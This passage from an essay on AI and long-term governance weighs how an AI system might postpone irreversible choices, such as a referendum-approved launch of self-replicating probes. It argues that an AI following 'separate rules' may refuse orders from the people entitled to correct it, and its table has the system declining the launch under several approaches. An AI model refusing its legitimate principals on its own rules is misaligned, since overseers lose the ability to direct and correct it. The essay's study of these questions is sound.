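For an AI system, "wait until viatopia" is a vaguer instruction than a list or a threshold. Somebody would have to certify that society had reached viatopia, and whoever held that power could release every postponed decision at once. Viatopia is more useful for comparing steps. Long before anyone agreed on what a viatopia was, a system could assess whether a proposal would leave people better or worse placed to decide later.

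### Choices that cannot wait

An AI system that helps people reflect has to make some choices before they finish, including choices that affect what they conclude. If it supplies arguments, as MacAskill hoped, it must decide which to present first. A commenter on Dai's post asks whether someone who wants to improve their ethics should begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, since what they learn first affects how they understand what they learn next. One adviser that taught a billion people in the same order could settle a moral question without intending to. It could reduce this danger by varying the order between groups and checking whether they reached different conclusions, which would show that the order had influenced the result.

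The system also needs some initial view of what counts as manipulation or a catastrophic mistake, and of who may take part in the reflection. It can ask people about these things, but it has to frame the questions.

Other choices have deadlines, such as whether to save a species that is about to die out. If every available option would lock something in, a rule against lock-in can't be used to choose between them. In that situation, MacAskill advises pushing for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", as quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). The reviewer complains that MacAskill pays too little attention to conscience. A future devoted to moral exploration is not neutral to someone whose conscience binds them to a settled faith.

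A system with a process-based target therefore needs rules for postponing decisions and a default for those it cannot postpone. A reasonable default is to choose the option that people who disagree could most easily reverse later, and to tell them promptly what it chose. The system can still choose wrongly, but they will know there is something to correct.

### Revising the rules

Separate rules raise the same problem at a higher level. If an ordinary majority can change them, they offer no protection, because it can repeal them and launch the probe the next day. If nobody can change them, adopting them was itself an irreversible decision, made early and in ignorance. One commenter on Dai's post considers holding future people to the values of 2026, but notes that earlier civilisations with the same idea would have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands.

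Ord considers the principle that humanity should lock in only the minimisation of lock-in. He prefers a commitment that is very difficult but not impossible to overturn, like a constitution. The natural standard for a separate rule is that changing it should take at least as much agreement as the decision it guards. A delay before any change takes effect would keep sponsors from using one moment of enthusiasm to win votes on both the rule and the decision.

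*How to make the future better* recommends that new institutions expire unless people reauthorise them. It cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Its main example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. The founding countries signed only interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and negotiations on permanent terms began five years later. Because AI could make twenty years an extremely long time, the essay suggests that a law might instead expire after computers have done a certain amount of work.

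Expiry suits some parts of a rule better than others. The body that enforces the rule is less likely to become Hanson's permanent regime if its powers lapse unless renewed. Permission to take an irreversible step should also lapse, so that nobody can use an old approval after circumstances have changed. But the requirement for broad agreement should stay in force until people vote to replace it, because if it lapsed, whoever acted first could take the irreversible step.

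Separate rules also make an AI system less obedient, since it will sometimes refuse an order from the people entitled to correct it. This is a much smaller problem if the rule only requires the system to decline, because people who think a refusal is wrong can do the work themselves or change the rule. A system that also stopped others from acting would be an enforcer like Forethought's nightwatchman, and people might never be able to overrule it.

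### A proposal to launch probes

Suppose a coalition of countries has built a launcher near the sun, and 62 per cent of voters in a worldwide referendum approve sending self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy. The coalition asks an AI system to carry out the launch.

| Approach | What the system does | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the process | Advises delay, then launches if the majority insists | One hasty majority is enough |
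| Reserved list | Declines and refers the proposal to a larger body | Builders design a craft that the list doesn't cover |
| Sliding scale | Declines until support is much broader | Builders win approval for one part at a time |
| Long reflection | Declines until people have settled what they value | A rival launches first |

A system that trusted the process would have a strong case for delay, because waiting a year loses only about one five-billionth of what humanity could settle. A sensible public would postpone the launch each year. But it would have to make that choice every time, because the launch would go ahead the first time its supporters won.

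The list covers the proposal, since self-replicating probes are an obvious entry. The coalition might then propose a telescope that mines asteroids to repair itself and could copy itself after a software change. *How to make the future better* suggests a broader clause that would allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or if it were verifiably for science and not for acquiring resources. The telescope might pass the scientific test, so inspectors would have to examine its capabilities as well as its purpose.

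On a sliding scale, 62 per cent is far too little. Moldovanu and Rosar's formula would require 91 per cent if people gave each period 99 per cent of the weight of the one before. The coalition could seek separate approval for three modest-looking steps: the launcher, a replicator test on an asteroid and one probe to a nearby star. That single probe could start the settlement of the galaxy, so the system would have to apply the full threshold to it.

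Waiting 10,000 years for a long reflection would put only about two millionths of the reachable universe out of reach. The danger is that a rival launches first. With the values used earlier, where a launch achieves 50 per cent of the best future now, 60 per cent after reflection and 30 per cent if a rival goes first, a 10,000-year wait is worthwhile only if the rival's chance of launching stays below about one in 25,000 a year. Keeping it that low would require inspecting every large launcher for the whole period. This is the lasting enforcement that Hanson fears, though these inspections would cover far less of life than he describes.

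The approaches work better together here than separately. A clause on travel beyond the solar system identifies the decision, a high threshold applies to it, and voters have little reason to hurry because little is lost by waiting. These rules would not restrain a country whose AI systems don't follow them. 80,000 Hours warns that if groups rush to settle beyond Earth without governance, it will become much harder to agree on a shared period of reflection. Countries would therefore need to adopt the clause before any of them could launch such a mission.
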